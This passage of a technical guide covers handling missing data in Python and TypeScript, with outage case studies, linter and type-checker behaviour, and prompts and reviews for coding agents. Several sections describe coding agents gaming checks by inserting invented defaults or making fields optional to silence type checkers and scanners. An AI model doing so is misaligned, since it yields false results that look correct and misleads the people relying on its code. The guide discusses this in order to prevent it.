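An order without a weight now stops the program with `KeyError: 'weight_kg'`. Stopping is appropriate when a missing weight can only be a mistake and someone is there to correct it, as in a script that a person runs and watches.

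Square brackets check only that the key exists. A weight of 0 still gives free postage. If the weight arrives as the text `"20"`, Python repeats the text four times for an American parcel, giving postage of `"20202020"`. When the key is missing, the error may also come too late, for example after the shop has taken the customer's money.

### Check each record once, on arrival

A program that uses the same record in several places should check it when it arrives. Pydantic, a Python library, does this with a schema that the programmer writes as a class:

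```python
from typing import Literal
from pydantic import BaseModel, Field, ValidationError

class Order(BaseModel):
    order_id: str
    weight_kg: float = Field(gt=0)    # required, and above zero
    country: Literal["US", "CA"]      # required, and one of these

def postage(order: Order):
    return order.weight_kg * RATES[order.country]

order = Order.model_validate(record)
```

If the record is faulty, the last line raises a `ValidationError` that lists every invalid field. Pydantic's normal mode converts the text `"20"` to the number 20.0, while its strict mode rejects the text. In both modes, `postage` can only receive a number.

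In a Pydantic class, a field without a default is required. If the weight field were changed to `weight_kg: float = 1.0`, a missing weight would no longer raise a `ValidationError` and would again be set to 1 kg. Reviewers should therefore read schema changes as closely as changes to the code.

The check belongs in the program that uses the values. The *FAQ* for Cap'n Proto, a rival to Google's Protobuf format, explains what can happen otherwise. Suppose two programs exchange messages through a third, which uses only the address on each message to forward it. The developers make a required field optional, then update and test their two programs. But the program in the middle still has the old schema, and its Protobuf parser checks the whole message. It rejects the new messages, along with any others in the same batch, so unrelated systems fail too.

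The FAQ claims that Google had many failures like this. Its author has a product that competes with Protocol Buffers, but Protocol Buffers' own *Language Guide (proto 2)* still warns that "Required Is Forever".

### Return "unknown" to the caller

Sometimes a missing weight is normal. A checkout page may need to show an order before anyone has weighed the parcel. In that case the schema can declare the weight as `float | None`, and the function can pass the gap on:

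```python
def postage(order: Order) -> float | None:
    if order.weight_kg is None:
        return None
    return order.weight_kg * RATES[order.country]
```

The page can then show a message that the shop will confirm the postage after weighing. The page's code should test `cost is None`, because `if not cost` would also catch free postage.

`None` gives no reason for the gap. If the caller has to treat an unweighed parcel differently from a broken scale, the function can return a small type of its own:

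```python
from dataclasses import dataclass

@dataclass
class Unknown:
    reason: str    # "not weighed yet", "scale fault"
```

FHIR's codes for absent data serve the same purpose in health records. Adding an `Unknown` to a number raises a `TypeError`, so a caller that doesn't handle it can't produce a false total. Every caller does have to handle the extra case, but a type checker can find many that don't.

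### Use NaN in tables, and count the gaps

When an analyst loads a year's orders into pandas, missing weights usually appear as `NaN` ("not a number"), a special value for undefined or unavailable numbers. Multiplying `NaN` by a rate gives `NaN`, so the postage for an order with no recorded weight is also unknown. This suits large tables, where one gap shouldn't stop the whole calculation.

NaN causes trouble when the analyst summarises the column, because some functions skip it without a warning. The table shows the results for a column that holds 4.0, a missing value and 6.0.

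| Function | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Python's `sum` and `statistics.mean` | NaN |
| `numpy.mean` on a NumPy array | NaN |
| `numpy.nanmean` | 5.0 |
| pandas `.mean()` | 5.0 |
| pandas `.sum()` | 10.0 |
| SQL's `AVG`, with a null for the gap | 5.0 |
| Python's `max` | 6.0, but NaN if the gap comes first |

If every value is missing, pandas `.sum()` returns 0.0, so a month with no recorded weights would appear as a month in which the shop shipped 0 kg. `.sum(min_count=1)` returns NaN instead. Printing `.count()` beside each average or total also helps, because it shows how many values aren't missing.

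Comparisons with NaN also need care, because `NaN > 30` is false. Code that sends parcels above 30 kg by freight and everything else by post will send unweighed parcels by post.

### Set the bad records aside and report them

Suppose the shop has a batch of 10,000 American orders, and three of them have no recorded weight. The other 9,997 cost $8 each to send. The three are 20 kg parcels that should cost $80 each, so the correct total is $80,216.

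| Approach | What the user sees | What happens to the three orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| stop at the first gap | an error about `weight_kg`, and no total | they wait, and so do thousands of complete orders |
| skip them silently | "Postage: $79,976" | nobody sends them until the customers complain |
| use a default of 1 kg | "Postage: $79,988" | the shop charges $4 for each instead of $80 |
| set them aside | "9,997 orders, $79,976. 3 set aside: no weight" | somebody weighs them |

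The two false totals are within 0.3% of the correct one, so the user has no reason to doubt either of them. Setting the orders aside gives the same $79,976 as skipping them, but the user knows that it is incomplete and which orders to fix. With the first `Order` class, in which the weight is required, the code is short:

```python
orders, rejected = [], []
for record in records:
    try:
        orders.append(Order.model_validate(record))
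    except ValidationError as error:
        rejected.append((record, error))

if not records or len(rejected) > 10:
    raise RuntimeError(f"{len(rejected)} of {len(records)} rejected")

total = sum(postage(order) for order in orders)
print(f"{len(orders)} orders, ${total:,.0f}")
for record, error in rejected:
    print("set aside:", record.get("order_id"), error)
```

The program checks the whole batch before it does anything else. If it printed shipping labels as it went and stopped at order 4,112, running it again would reprint the first 4,111 labels.

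Setting records aside works only if somebody looks at them. If nobody does, the result is the same as skipping them silently.

### When the whole batch should stop

Three faulty orders are probably three separate mistakes, while 3,000 probably share one cause, such as a renamed field. The program above therefore stops if it has to reject more than 10 orders.

That limit comes from the shop's usual number of rejects. If the shop normally sets aside 3 orders per batch and the mistakes are independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 3. The chance of more than 10 rejects in an ordinary batch is then about 0.03%, so a daily batch would stop unnecessarily about once in nine years. Real mistakes tend to cluster, which makes such stops more frequent, but a cluster is usually worth investigating.

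A limit of 1% would be easier to explain, but it would allow 100 rejects. If a supplier with 50 orders in the batch renamed the field, all 50 would fail and the batch would still go through. A limit of 10 rejects would stop it. But 10 rejects would be half of a batch of 20 orders, so a program that handles batches of very different sizes also needs a percentage limit.

The `not records` test covers an empty file, which has no rejects and would otherwise pass. The limit on rejects should be zero for some results. If an accountant has to match a year's payments to a bank statement, one missing payment makes the totals disagree.

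### Store an estimate as an estimate

The shop may need a postage budget before anyone has weighed the three parcels. It could estimate each at 18 kg, the median for that product, and store the estimate in one of two ways:

```python
{"weight_kg": 18.0, "weight_is_estimate": True}

{"weight_kg": None, "weight_estimate_kg": 18.0,
 "estimate_method": "median for this product"}
```

In the first record, an older program that reads the weight but not the flag will treat 18.0 as a measurement. In the second, that program finds `None`, so the separate field is safer. The budget should also show the estimated amount separately, for example as "$80,192, of which $216 is estimated".

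A coding agent might offer to have a language model fill in missing values. In *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026), Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues compared five language models with six other methods on 29 tables. They removed up to 20% of the values themselves, so they knew the right answers. On the 20 public tables, the best language models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better than the older methods. On the nine artificial tables, the older methods did better, including MICE, which predicts each column from the others.

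Mangussi and colleagues think the models did well on the public tables because they had been trained on similar data. The researchers also chose those tables by asking a Gemini model for suggestions, which favours tables in the models' training data. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do on a shop's private orders. The artificial tables aren't much like those orders either. A random generator produced them and their columns have no meaning, whereas a model may well be able to estimate roughly what a toaster weighs. A shop that wants to use such estimates can hide some of its known weights and check how closely the model recovers them.

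### When stopping does more harm

Stopping a postage program delays some parcels. The Google and Cloudflare outages described earlier did far more damage, and they are a serious objection to failing fast.

According to Google's report, as reproduced by Ventrata, engineers added the faulty quota check to Service Control on 29 May 2025 and released it one region at a time to expose bugs early. But the faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none did until 12 June, when Google released one with blank fields to all regions at once.

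The crash also made recovery harder. In the larger regions, many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database table they all read. Google had not given them randomized exponential backoff, in which each copy waits a random and increasingly long time before each retry.

Filling the blank field with a default might not have helped. If the field was a usage limit, a default of 0 could have caused every request under that policy to be refused, resulting in an outage even though nothing crashed.

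After the recovery, Google froze all changes to Service Control. It promised the fail-open design and feature flags mentioned earlier. It also promised to add the missing backoff, improve its tests of error handling, and distribute global data in stages, with time to detect faults.

Cloudflare's outage began with a change to database permissions. The query that built the list of traits for its bot-detection model worked correctly only when it could read just one database. After the change it could read two, so it added duplicates to the list. The proxies normally used about 60 traits, and the duplicates took the list past their limit of 200. The older proxy then produced the false scores of 0, while the newer one called `unwrap()`, a Rust function that, like Python's square brackets, returns a value or stops.

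The newer proxy therefore failed fast, but its error message was "called Result::unwrap() on an Err value", which didn't identify the file or the limit. Cloudflare's systems also produced a new file every five minutes, sometimes a good one, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers at first suspected an attack. Customers' traffic began to fail at 11:28, and the team was not confident of the cause until 13:37. A message such as "bot file has too many traits, limit 200" would probably have saved much of that time.

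The systems that add debugging details to uncaught errors also used so much processing power that they slowed the network. Cloudflare said it would prevent this, add more switches for turning features off everywhere, and review how every part of the proxy behaves on an error. Apart from Google's freeze, these were plans the two companies announced within days of the outages, so they don't show what either company later built.

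### Keep the last configuration that worked

A program that regularly loads new settings can avoid both the crash and the invented value by keeping the old settings when the new ones fail the check:

```python
def refresh(current, path):
    try:
        return load_and_check(path)
    except (OSError, ValueError) as error:
        alert(f"kept the old settings: {error}")
        return current
```

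Here `load_and_check` and `alert` stand for functions the team writes. The alert is essential, because without it the program could run on old settings for months. The program has no old settings when it first starts, so it should stop if the first file is faulty.

This fallback doesn't invent a measurement. With an hour-old list of traits, Cloudflare's model might have missed a new kind of bot, but it would still have calculated each score from the actual request, whereas a score of 0 wasn't calculated at all. Cloudflare ended the main outage by manually restoring an earlier list, which this function does automatically.

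Reusing the last known value is riskier for measurements. A doctor can use yesterday's potassium result if the screen shows yesterday's date. Without the date, it looks like today's result and becomes a fabricating default. Old settings can also be dangerous. The previous version of an access list may still include someone the company dismissed this morning, so the team should decide in advance how old each kind of file may get.

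### What Protobuf removed and then restored

Programmers can write all of these replacements only if the data format distinguishes a missing value from a real one. Google removed that distinction for numbers in version 3 of Protobuf and later had to restore it.

In version 2 of Protocol Buffers, a program could check whether a field had a value. If a schema gave `results_per_page` a default of 10 and the sender left it out, reading the field returned 10, but `has_results_per_page()` returned false. *Protobuf Buffers v3.0.0-alpha-1*, the announcement of the first test release of version 3, lists the removal of this tracking for simple values, along with the removal of required fields and custom defaults. Removing the tracking was meant to make Protobuf software easier to write. Without it, a record could be a plain structure in languages such as Go, where a number field always holds some number.

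In the discussion that Yoav H started in 2016, another programmer complained that he could no longer check whether a field existed. The official workaround was to wrap the number in its own small message, because Protobuf still tracked whether a message was present. According to Protocol Buffers' *How To Implement Field Presence for Proto3*, users found these wrappers inefficient and awkward, and the designers brought back tracking for fields labeled `optional`. This tracking was experimental in release 3.12 and has been on by default since 3.15.

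Restoring tracking was harder than keeping it would have been. Existing software already used the internal label "optional" for version 3 fields without tracking. If the designers had changed the label's meaning, old programs would probably have dropped the new information without an error. So they put each tracked field in a hidden group with one member, because old programs could already track groups.

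Even with tracking, the programmer has to ask. In Python, reading an unset number still returns 0, so the code needs a check:

```python
if order.HasField("weight_kg"):
    cost = order.weight_kg * rate
else:
    cost = None
```

A validation rule may not catch a missing value either. Protovalidate's documentation, *Standard validation rules*, explains that this Protobuf checking tool skips all of a tracked field's rules if the field is unset, unless one of them marks the field as required. A rule that the weight must be above zero would therefore accept an order with no weight.

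No version of Protobuf tracks whether a list was set. According to its documentation, a program can't tell an empty list from an absent one. A hospital that sends allergies as a Protobuf list therefore needs a separate field to record whether anyone asked the patient.

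## What linters and type checkers can detect

A linter can list every `.get` with a default in a large project within seconds, but a harmless default can look identical to one that invents data, as in the asbestos program described earlier. To tell them apart, a tool needs information from outside the line, such as which fields a record must have or where the program sends the value. Ready-made linter rules rarely use such information. A type checker, which reads declared types without running the code, can use some of it, and so can a rule that a team writes for its own data.

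### Rules that recommend defaults

Some ready-made rules steer programmers towards defaults. AWS's *Risky use of dict get method*, from Amazon's collection of code checks, gives a pair of examples that come down to this:

```python
# noncompliant
try:
    count = mydict[key]
except KeyError:
    count = 0

# compliant
count = mydict.get(key, 0)
```

Both versions return 0 for a missing key, so the approved one is shorter but no more accurate. Plain `.get` already prevents a `KeyError` by returning `None`, but the rule's description warns against calling it without a default and adds that a default helps prevent the error. A programmer who follows this advice replaces `None`, which shows that the value is missing, with a number.

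Other rules concern style. Pylint's *consider-using-get / R1715* replaces an `if`/`else` block with a single call, `knights.get("Gallahad", "")`, for simpler and more idiomatic code. Astral's *if-else-block-instead-of-dict-get (SIM401)* describes the same rule in Ruff, a widely used Python linter, and Sourcery's *Default Get* describes a similar automatic rewrite. These rewrites don't add a default, because the programmer had already written one in the `else` branch, but they make it harder for a reviewer to notice than a separate line such as `weight = 1.0`.

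Astral's *falsy-dict-get-fallback (RUF056)*, an experimental Ruff rule, flags the `False` in `if user.get("is_suspended", False):` as redundant because `None` is also falsy. Removing it doesn't change the code's behavior, so a suspended user whose record lacks the field still gets in, but a reviewer who searches for defaults will no longer find this one.

Rule S6464 from Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, has a different purpose. *SonarCloud detects wrong list or dictionary access leading to IndexError/KeyError* explains that the rule looks for keys that don't exist in order to find code that will crash. Sonar lists five remedies: two supply a default value, one uses a lookup that returns `None`, one catches the `KeyError`, and one tests whether the key is present. Sonar's corrected example uses the test. If the programmer misspelled the key, the right repair is to correct the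 spelling, because all five remedies would hide the mistake.

### Rules for swallowed exceptions

Two Ruff rules can find some of the `except` blocks that hide a missing value. Astral's *blind-except (BLE001)* reports code that catches `Exception` or `BaseException`, which cover nearly every error. Astral's *try-except-pass (S110)* reports a handler that does nothing. The table shows how the two rules treat different handlers around `potassium = float(record["potassium"])`.

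| Handler | BLE001 | S110 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `except Exception: pass` | reports it | reports it |
| `except Exception: potassium = 0` | reports it | misses it |
| `except Exception:` followed by `logging.exception(...)` and `potassium = 0` | misses it | misses it |
| `except KeyError: potassium = 0` | misses it | misses it |
| `except KeyError: pass` | misses it | misses it by default |
| `except: potassium = 0` | misses it | misses it |

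The third handler passes because BLE001 exempts code that logs the full error. Astral made this exemption because programmers commonly log an error to pass on its details. The log helps whoever reads it, but the patient's record still shows a potassium of 0. Ruff's *Allow more logging methods (BLE001)* records a later change that widened the exemption to lower logging levels, including `debug`, which many teams switch off in normal use.

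The last handler has no exception type. Kitaev noted in *Fix BLE001 false-positive on raise ... from None* that BLE001's documentation had incorrectly described the rule as covering such handlers. Another Ruff rule, E722, does report them.

S110 comes from Bandit, a security linter. OpenStack's *B110* explains that an unusual number of errors can be a sign of an attack, so programs should at least log them. It accepts that programmers sometimes have good reason to ignore a specific exception, and Ruff's version doesn't flag code that does so unless a team changes a setting. This exemption is a poor fit for detecting invented values, because programs catch a missing field with a specific exception, `except KeyError`.

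Following one linter rule can also hide a problem from another. In Refurb, another Python linter, *with_suppress.py* recommends `with suppress(FileNotFoundError):` in place of a `try` block that ends in `pass`. The new code still silently ignores the error, but S110 doesn't flag it because the `except` and `pass` are gone.

Many projects don't run BLE001 or S110. Astral's *Rules* lists over 900 rules for Ruff, but according to Astral's settings page, Ruff turns on only the groups E4, E7, E9 and F by default. BLE001 and S110 belong to other groups, so the default configuration doesn't flag broad handlers, except those with no exception type.

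Ruff also has three rules for passwords in source code. They flag a string assigned to a variable, passed as a named argument, or set as a parameter's default if the name suggests a password. In `os.environ.get("SECRET_KEY", "dev-secret")`, the secret is an unnamed second argument, so these rules probably miss it.

### Replacing `||` with `??` in JavaScript

For TypeScript, typescript-eslint's *prefer-nullish-coalescing* rule reports `||` where `??` may be the better choice. It also covers longer equivalents, such as an `if` statement that fills in a value when a variable is falsy. For `patient.pain_score || 5`, the rule suggests `patient.pain_score ?? 5`, which keeps a recorded 0. The rule allows the default itself, so `record.potassium ?? 4.0` passes.

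The rule also depends on the declared types. It works only when TypeScript's `strictNullChecks` setting is on, because that setting makes TypeScript track which values may be null. If a programmer has declared `pain_score` as a plain number, the rule won't flag a `||` default for it, even if the outside service often sends null. By default, the rule also ignores `||` inside conditions, where programmers usually want to treat every falsy value alike. Biome's *useNullishCoalescing* describes a similar rule in another linter, which reports violations only as information unless a team raises the severity.

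### Declaring which fields must exist

In Python, a `TypedDict` declares the keys of a dictionary and the type of each value. Foster (2021), in *PEP 655*, proposed labels for marking individual keys as required or possibly missing, and Python 3.11 added them:

```python
from typing import NotRequired, TypedDict

class Order(TypedDict):
    order_id: str
    country: str
    weight_kg: NotRequired[float]    # absent until someone weighs it
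```

Python's current specification, *Typed dictionaries*, says that every record of a type must contain that type's required keys. Type checkers differ in how they treat keys that aren't required. Traut (2021), who worked on Microsoft's type checker pyright, announced that pyright would report looking up such a key, as in `order["weight_kg"]`, as an error unless the code had first tested for it. mypy, another type checker, allows the lookup and leaves the programmer to make sure the key is present. Its developers wanted to avoid false alarms in older code that already ensured this in some other way.

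Pyright also treats the result of `order.get("weight_kg")` as "a number or `None`", and reports code that multiplies it without checking for `None`. If a function declares its result as `float | None`, like `postage` in the previous section, Pyright reports any line that adds the result to a total without handling `None`. This is the most useful thing a type checker does about missing values, because it makes the programmer decide how to handle them.

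A default is also the quickest way to make the error go away. Teams often tell a coding agent to continue until the type checker reports nothing, and the agent could get there in three steps:

| Code | Pyright's response |
| --- | --- |
| `order["weight_kg"] * 4` | error, because the key may be absent |
| `order.get("weight_kg") * 4` | error, because the value may be `None` |
| `order.get("weight_kg", 0) * 4` | no error |

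The third version charges no postage for unweighed parcels. Testing for `None` and telling the customer that the postage is not yet known would also satisfy pyright, but it takes more code and a decision about what the page should show. Agents could plausibly choose the shorter fix, but nobody seems to have measured how often they do.

Mypy can also lead an agent to invent a value when a program builds a record. In an example from its documentation, a film record has a name but no year, and mypy reports an error because the type requires both. Adding a made-up value, such as `'year': 0`, clears the error.

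### What type checkers miss

A type checker relies on the declarations and doesn't look at the data. Python's JSON reader returns a value of type `Any`, which turns off checking, so `order: Order = json.loads(text)` passes even if the text contains no country. Only a run-time check, such as the Pydantic class in the previous section, would find the missing field.

Type checkers also accept misspelled keys, such as `record["potasium"]`, when the record has a plain dictionary type. `dict[str, float]` declares that every value is a number, but not which keys exist. `dict[str, Any]` doesn't declare the type of the values either. Python's original proposal for `TypedDict` gave as its reason that a plain dictionary type can't specify a separate type for each key, such as text for a film's name and a number for its year. Ruff's rule ANN401 reports functions that declare a parameter or result as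 `Any`, but it may miss `dict[str, Any]`, where the `Any` is inside another type.

Type checkers may miss a renamed field even when the code uses a `TypedDict`. Suppose the laboratory supplier renames `potassium` to `potassium_mmol_l`, and the hospital updates its `TypedDict` to match. Type checkers then report every `record["potassium"]` left in the code, but most accept `record.get("potassium", 4.0)` because that call can't crash. A contributor to the Python forum thread *TypedDict operations with unknown literal keys* argued for reporting such calls, since a `.get` with an undeclared key probably means somebody renamed or removed the field.

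One difficulty is that a record may contain keys that its `TypedDict` doesn't declare. According to *The varying strictness of TypedDict*, Python 3.15 lets a programmer mark the type as closed, which rules out extra keys. Looking up an undeclared key in a closed type is almost certainly a mistake, so a checker could report it with few false alarms.

### AIRA's checks

The scanner that Parris built to compare agents' code with human code has 15 checks for code that hides a failure. It runs 13 of them automatically and leaves two to a human reviewer. Three are relevant to defaults:

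| Check | What it looks for | Severity in an audit of six company systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C03, broad exception suppression | code that swallows or neutralizes exceptions | varied |
| C04, distributed fallback | fallbacks scattered through the code, which weaken its guarantees | always low |
| C06, ambiguous return contracts | `None` or null that could mean either "nothing there" or "the lookup failed" | always medium |

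The audit produced 4,120 findings, of which 1,239 came from C03 and 681 from C04. Parris reserves the high rating for code that clearly conceals a failure, and rates fallbacks low because they may be acceptable in context. This is reasonable for a scanner that has no access to the schema, but a team that blocks only changes with high-severity findings will never block one because of a fallback, even if the fallback invents a price.

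The severity ratings can also favour the wrong repair. C06 may report a medium finding for a function that returns `None` for an unweighed parcel. If the function instead returned the postage for an invented weight of 1 kg, C04 would report a low finding at most. An agent that edits code to reduce the severity of its findings could therefore replace a missing value with a false number. Returning a reason with the missing value, such as "not weighed yet", resolves the C06 finding without inventing anything.

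AIRA also mostly examines one file at a time. If one file supplies the default and another prints it in a report, it doesn't connect the two.

### A rule built from the schema

A team can write a linter rule that identifies required fields and reports defaults only on those. Such a default takes effect only when a field that should always be present is missing, so it hides an error. Type checkers generally accept the default because it causes no type error.

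Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for patterns, lets teams write their own rules. The rule sketched below covers the Pydantic `Order` class from the previous section, in which all three fields are required. A team should test it on a few known examples before relying on it.

```yaml
rules:
  - id: default-on-required-field
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: The schema requires this field, so a default would hide a fault.
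    patterns:
      - pattern-either:
          - pattern: $RECORD.get("$FIELD", $DEFAULT)
          - pattern: $RECORD.get("$FIELD") or $DEFAULT
          - pattern: getattr($RECORD, "$FIELD", $DEFAULT)
      - metavariable-regex:
          metavariable: $FIELD
          regex: ^(order_id|weight_kg|country)$
```

The words that begin with a dollar sign stand for any code in that position, and the last line restricts the field names to those that the schema requires. A short script can produce the list of names, so that it stays up to date when the schema changes:

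```python
required = [name for name, field in Order.model_fields.items()
            if field.is_required()]
```

The rule will raise some false alarms because it checks only the field's name. For example, `country` may be required in an order but optional in a customer's profile, where an empty string could be a harmless default on a printed page. The rule will also miss some defaults that invent data, because it doesn't cover optional fields, `except` blocks, or lookups where the field's name is stored in a variable.

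### Comparing the rule with flagging every default

Two measures describe how well such a rule works. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, and recall is the share of the real problems that it finds. Suppose a project has 400 defaults, of which 20 fabricate data. These counts are invented, as are the results for the schema rule:

| Rule | Defaults reported | Fabricating defaults among them | Precision | Recall |
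| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| report every default | 400 | 20 | 5% | 100% |
| report defaults on required fields | 30 | 18 | 60% | 90% |

If each report takes two minutes to judge, the full list takes more than 13 hours and the short one takes an hour. That works out to 40 minutes per fabricating default on the full list and a little over three minutes on the short one.

The full list has perfect recall only if the reviewer recognises every fabricating default in it. A reviewer who has just approved 19 harmless defaults in a row may well approve the twentieth without much thought. If reviewers recognise 95% of the fabricating defaults on the short list, they find about 17. To find as many on the full list, they would have to recognise about 86% of the fabricating defaults among its 400 reports.

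The schema rule's recall depends on how many of the required fields the schema marks as required. If the team had marked only half of them, the rule would find about 9 of the 20, and the short list would make the code look safer than it is. An agent can cause the same problem by making a field optional to clear a report.

In this example, the rule leaves 370 defaults unreported, and two of them fabricate data. One might be `record.get("allergies", [])`, if the hospital's schema marks allergies as optional. The team can add a second list for the few fields where a wrong value can injure someone or give an intruder access to a system, and report every default on those fields, whether or not the schema requires them.

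## How to instruct an agent and review its code for invented data

Before an agent writes code, a team can tell it which missing values it may fill in. Once the code exists, the team can run linters and type checkers, review the code, test it on damaged records and count how often it uses its defaults. Instructions take the least effort, but tests give better evidence because they show what the program does when a value is missing.

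### What vendors and users tell agents

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* includes a starter prompt for Codex models with the rule "No broad catches or silent defaults". The prompt also forbids "success-shaped fallbacks" and requires the agent to pass errors on instead of swallowing them. OpenAI presumably added the rule because its models had been writing such code.

The same prompt asks the agent to make reasonable assumptions when details are missing. OpenAI seems to mean details of the request, such as where a button should go. But an agent could also apply this to data and assume a parcel's missing weight, so a team that uses this prompt should add an instruction not to assume missing values in the data.

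None of the prompts in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the guide to its newest models, covers defaults or error handling in code. According to the guide, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification where they would have made an assumption. That should help when an agent doesn't know what a missing field means. But the guide also offers prompts that make the model ask fewer questions and finish more work by itself, so a team that copies them may miss some useful questions.

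Anthropic's *Anti-Overengineering Prompt*, written for Claude Opus 4.5, tells the model not to add error handling, fallbacks or validation for situations that can't happen. It limits validation to the system's boundaries, such as user input and outside services. This instruction fits the practice of checking each record once, on arrival, but it works only if the program makes that check.

Some programmers have written similar instructions, which ask the agent to let errors reach the calling code and to read required fields without guarding against their absence. Some also ask the agent to reread its changes and, wherever the code returns a placeholder after a failure, make it raise a descriptive error instead. They have not measured the results, but their impression is that an agent often ignores an instruction while writing code and then spots the fault when rereading it.

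### Evidence that instructions work

The most relevant evidence is the experiment described earlier, in which agents gave far fewer wrong answers once a prompt allowed "cannot be determined", though it tested their answers rather than their code. OpenAI tuned its Codex starter prompt against internal tests of correctness and other qualities but reports no separate result for the rule on defaults.

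Adding rules can also make an agent worse. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that shorter system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before any request) raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding tests. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models and measured no loss on its coding evaluations.

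Neither result shows that a rule about defaults is unnecessary. If the companies' tests rarely include a missing field, an agent could invent more values without scoring lower.

A team can test its instruction by having an agent write the same program 20 times with it and 20 times without it, then running every version on a record that lacks a required field. If 12 of the programs written without the instruction invent a value and only 4 of those written with it do, a gap at least that large would occur about 2% of the time if the instruction had no effect. The team should repeat the test when it changes models. Provencher warns in *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* that guidance which helps other models may overconstrain GPT-6 Astra.

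### When an agent avoids every default

An agent told never to use defaults may break code that handles optional fields correctly. For example, a shop's system might omit `discount` from full-price orders. If the agent replaces `order.get("discount", 0)` with `order["discount"]`, the program will stop at the first full-price order.

Somebody would notice that crash on the first day. A field missing from one order in a thousand is a bigger problem, because the program may pass every test and then fail weeks later.

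The instruction therefore has to identify the fields. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends keeping words like "always" and "never" for true invariants, such as required output fields, and giving decision rules for matters of judgement. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends describing the wanted behaviour instead of the unwanted one, and giving the reason for it. An instruction for a shop's sales program could read:

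```text
Order records follow schemas/order.py.

The country and price fields are required. If either is absent, null or empty, the code should raise an error that names the field. A made-up country or price would produce an incorrect sales report that looks correct.

Optional: discount. If it is absent, there was no discount, so use 0.

Settings, such as the number of decimals: choose a sensible default.

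For any other field, ask what a missing value means. If you can't ask,
keep the value as None and list the field in your summary.
```

These instructions usually go in a standing instructions file stored with the code, named `AGENTS.md` for Codex and `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code. Anthropic advises keeping `CLAUDE.md` short and using most of it for the project's pitfalls. A project with 200 fields should therefore point the agent to the schema and list only the fields where a wrong value would do the most damage.

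### A review order

A reviewer can check an agent's defaults in four steps:

1. Search the diff, which is the list of changed lines, for anything that can supply a value.
2. Find each field's contract.
3. Trace where the value goes.
4. Record a verdict and the reason for it.

This command does most of the searching for changes made since the `main` version of a project:

```sh
git diff main | grep -E '^\+.*(\.get\(|getattr|setdefault| or |fillna|except|COALESCE|\|\||\?\?)'
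```

The search also returns plain `.get` calls, which are worth reading because a `None` can cause a program to skip a security check. It misses defaults in `else` branches, parameter lists and schemas, so the reviewer has to read those lines separately.

The five earlier questions for judging a default apply to the second and third steps. If nobody can find a contract for a field, the reviewer should ask the team that produces the data, because an agent's comment that a field "may be missing" could be a guess.

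### Ten lines, five defaults

Suppose an agent wrote this invented function, which adds up a shop's sales for each country:

```python
def sales_by_country(orders, settings):                               # 1
    totals = {}                                                       # 2
    for order in orders:                                              # 3
        country = order.get("country") or "US"                        # 4
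        try:                                                          # 5
            amount = float(order["price"]) - order.get("discount", 0) # 6
        except Exception:                                             # 7
            amount = 0                                                # 8
        totals[country] = totals.get(country, 0) + amount             # 9
    return {c: round(t, settings.get("decimals", 2)) for c, t in totals.items()} # 10
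```

The search finds lines 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The contract is in the model instruction above, and the shop's accountant uses the result to file sales taxes.

| Line | What it does | Contract | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | name the inputs, start an empty tally and go through the orders | none needed | no default |
| 4 | uses `"US"` if the country is missing | the country is required | remove |
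| 5 | starts the block whose errors line 7 catches | none needed | remove along with lines 7 and 8 |
| 6 | uses a discount of 0 if the field is absent | absent means no discount | keep |
| 7–8 | use an amount of 0 after any error | the price is required | remove |
| 9 | starts each country's total at 0 | true until the first order from that country | keep |
| 10 | rounds to 2 decimals unless a setting differs | the owner may choose | keep |

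Tracing the values shows that the two unsafe defaults cause different errors. Suppose a partner sends 40 Canadian orders at $50 each and calls the country field `country_code`. Line 4 would count those $2,000 of sales as US sales, but the shop's total would still be correct, so comparing it with the bank statement wouldn't reveal the error. If the partner had renamed the price field instead, line 8 would leave the $2,000 out of the total, which would then not match the bank statement.

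The discount on line 6 is safe by itself, but if the field is null, Python raises a `TypeError` because it can't subtract `None` from a number. The `except` block on line 7 catches the error and counts a $50 sale as $0. A reviewer who judged each line alone could miss this.

After the review, the function is shorter:

```python
def sales_by_country(orders, settings):
    totals = {}
    for order in orders:
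        country = order["country"]
        amount = float(order["price"]) - order.get("discount", 0)
        totals[country] = totals.get(country, 0) + amount
    return {c: round(t, settings.get("decimals", 2)) for c, t in totals.items()}
```

### The missing-field test

This version still has a fault that a test can find. For each input field, the test takes a good record and in turn removes the field, sets it to null and sets it to an empty string. Each time, the program must raise an error or return a marked unknown, such as `None`. It may return a normal-looking result only if the contract says what the missing, null or empty value means.

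The test below uses pytest, a Python testing tool, which runs the last function once for every combination of field and state.

```python
import pytest

GOOD = {"country": "CA", "price": 50, "discount": 5}
ALLOWED = {("discount", "absent"): {"CA": 50.0}}    # from the contract

def damage(field, state):
    order = dict(GOOD)
    if state == "absent":
        del order[field]
    else:
        order[field] = None if state == "null" else ""
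    return order

@pytest.mark.parametrize("state", ["absent", "null", "empty"])
@pytest.mark.parametrize("field", list(GOOD))
def test_missing_field(field, state):
    orders = [damage(field, state)]
    if (field, state) in ALLOWED:
        assert sales_by_country(orders, {}) == ALLOWED[field, state]
    else:
        with pytest.raises((KeyError, TypeError, ValueError)):
            sales_by_country(orders, {})
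```

The undamaged order gives `{"CA": 45.0}`. The damaged ones give these results:

| Field | State | Agent's version | Reviewed version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| country | absent | `{"US": 45.0}` | `KeyError` |
| country | null | `{"US": 45.0}` | `{None: 45.0}` |
| country | empty | `{"US": 45.0}` | `{"": 45.0}` |
| price | absent | `{"CA": 0}` | `KeyError` |
| price | null | `{"CA": 0}` | `TypeError` |
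| price | empty | `{"CA": 0}` | `ValueError` |
| discount | absent | `{"CA": 50.0}`, as the contract allows | `{"CA": 50.0}`, as the contract allows |
| discount | null | `{"CA": 0}` | `TypeError` |
| discount | empty | `{"CA": 0}` | `TypeError` |

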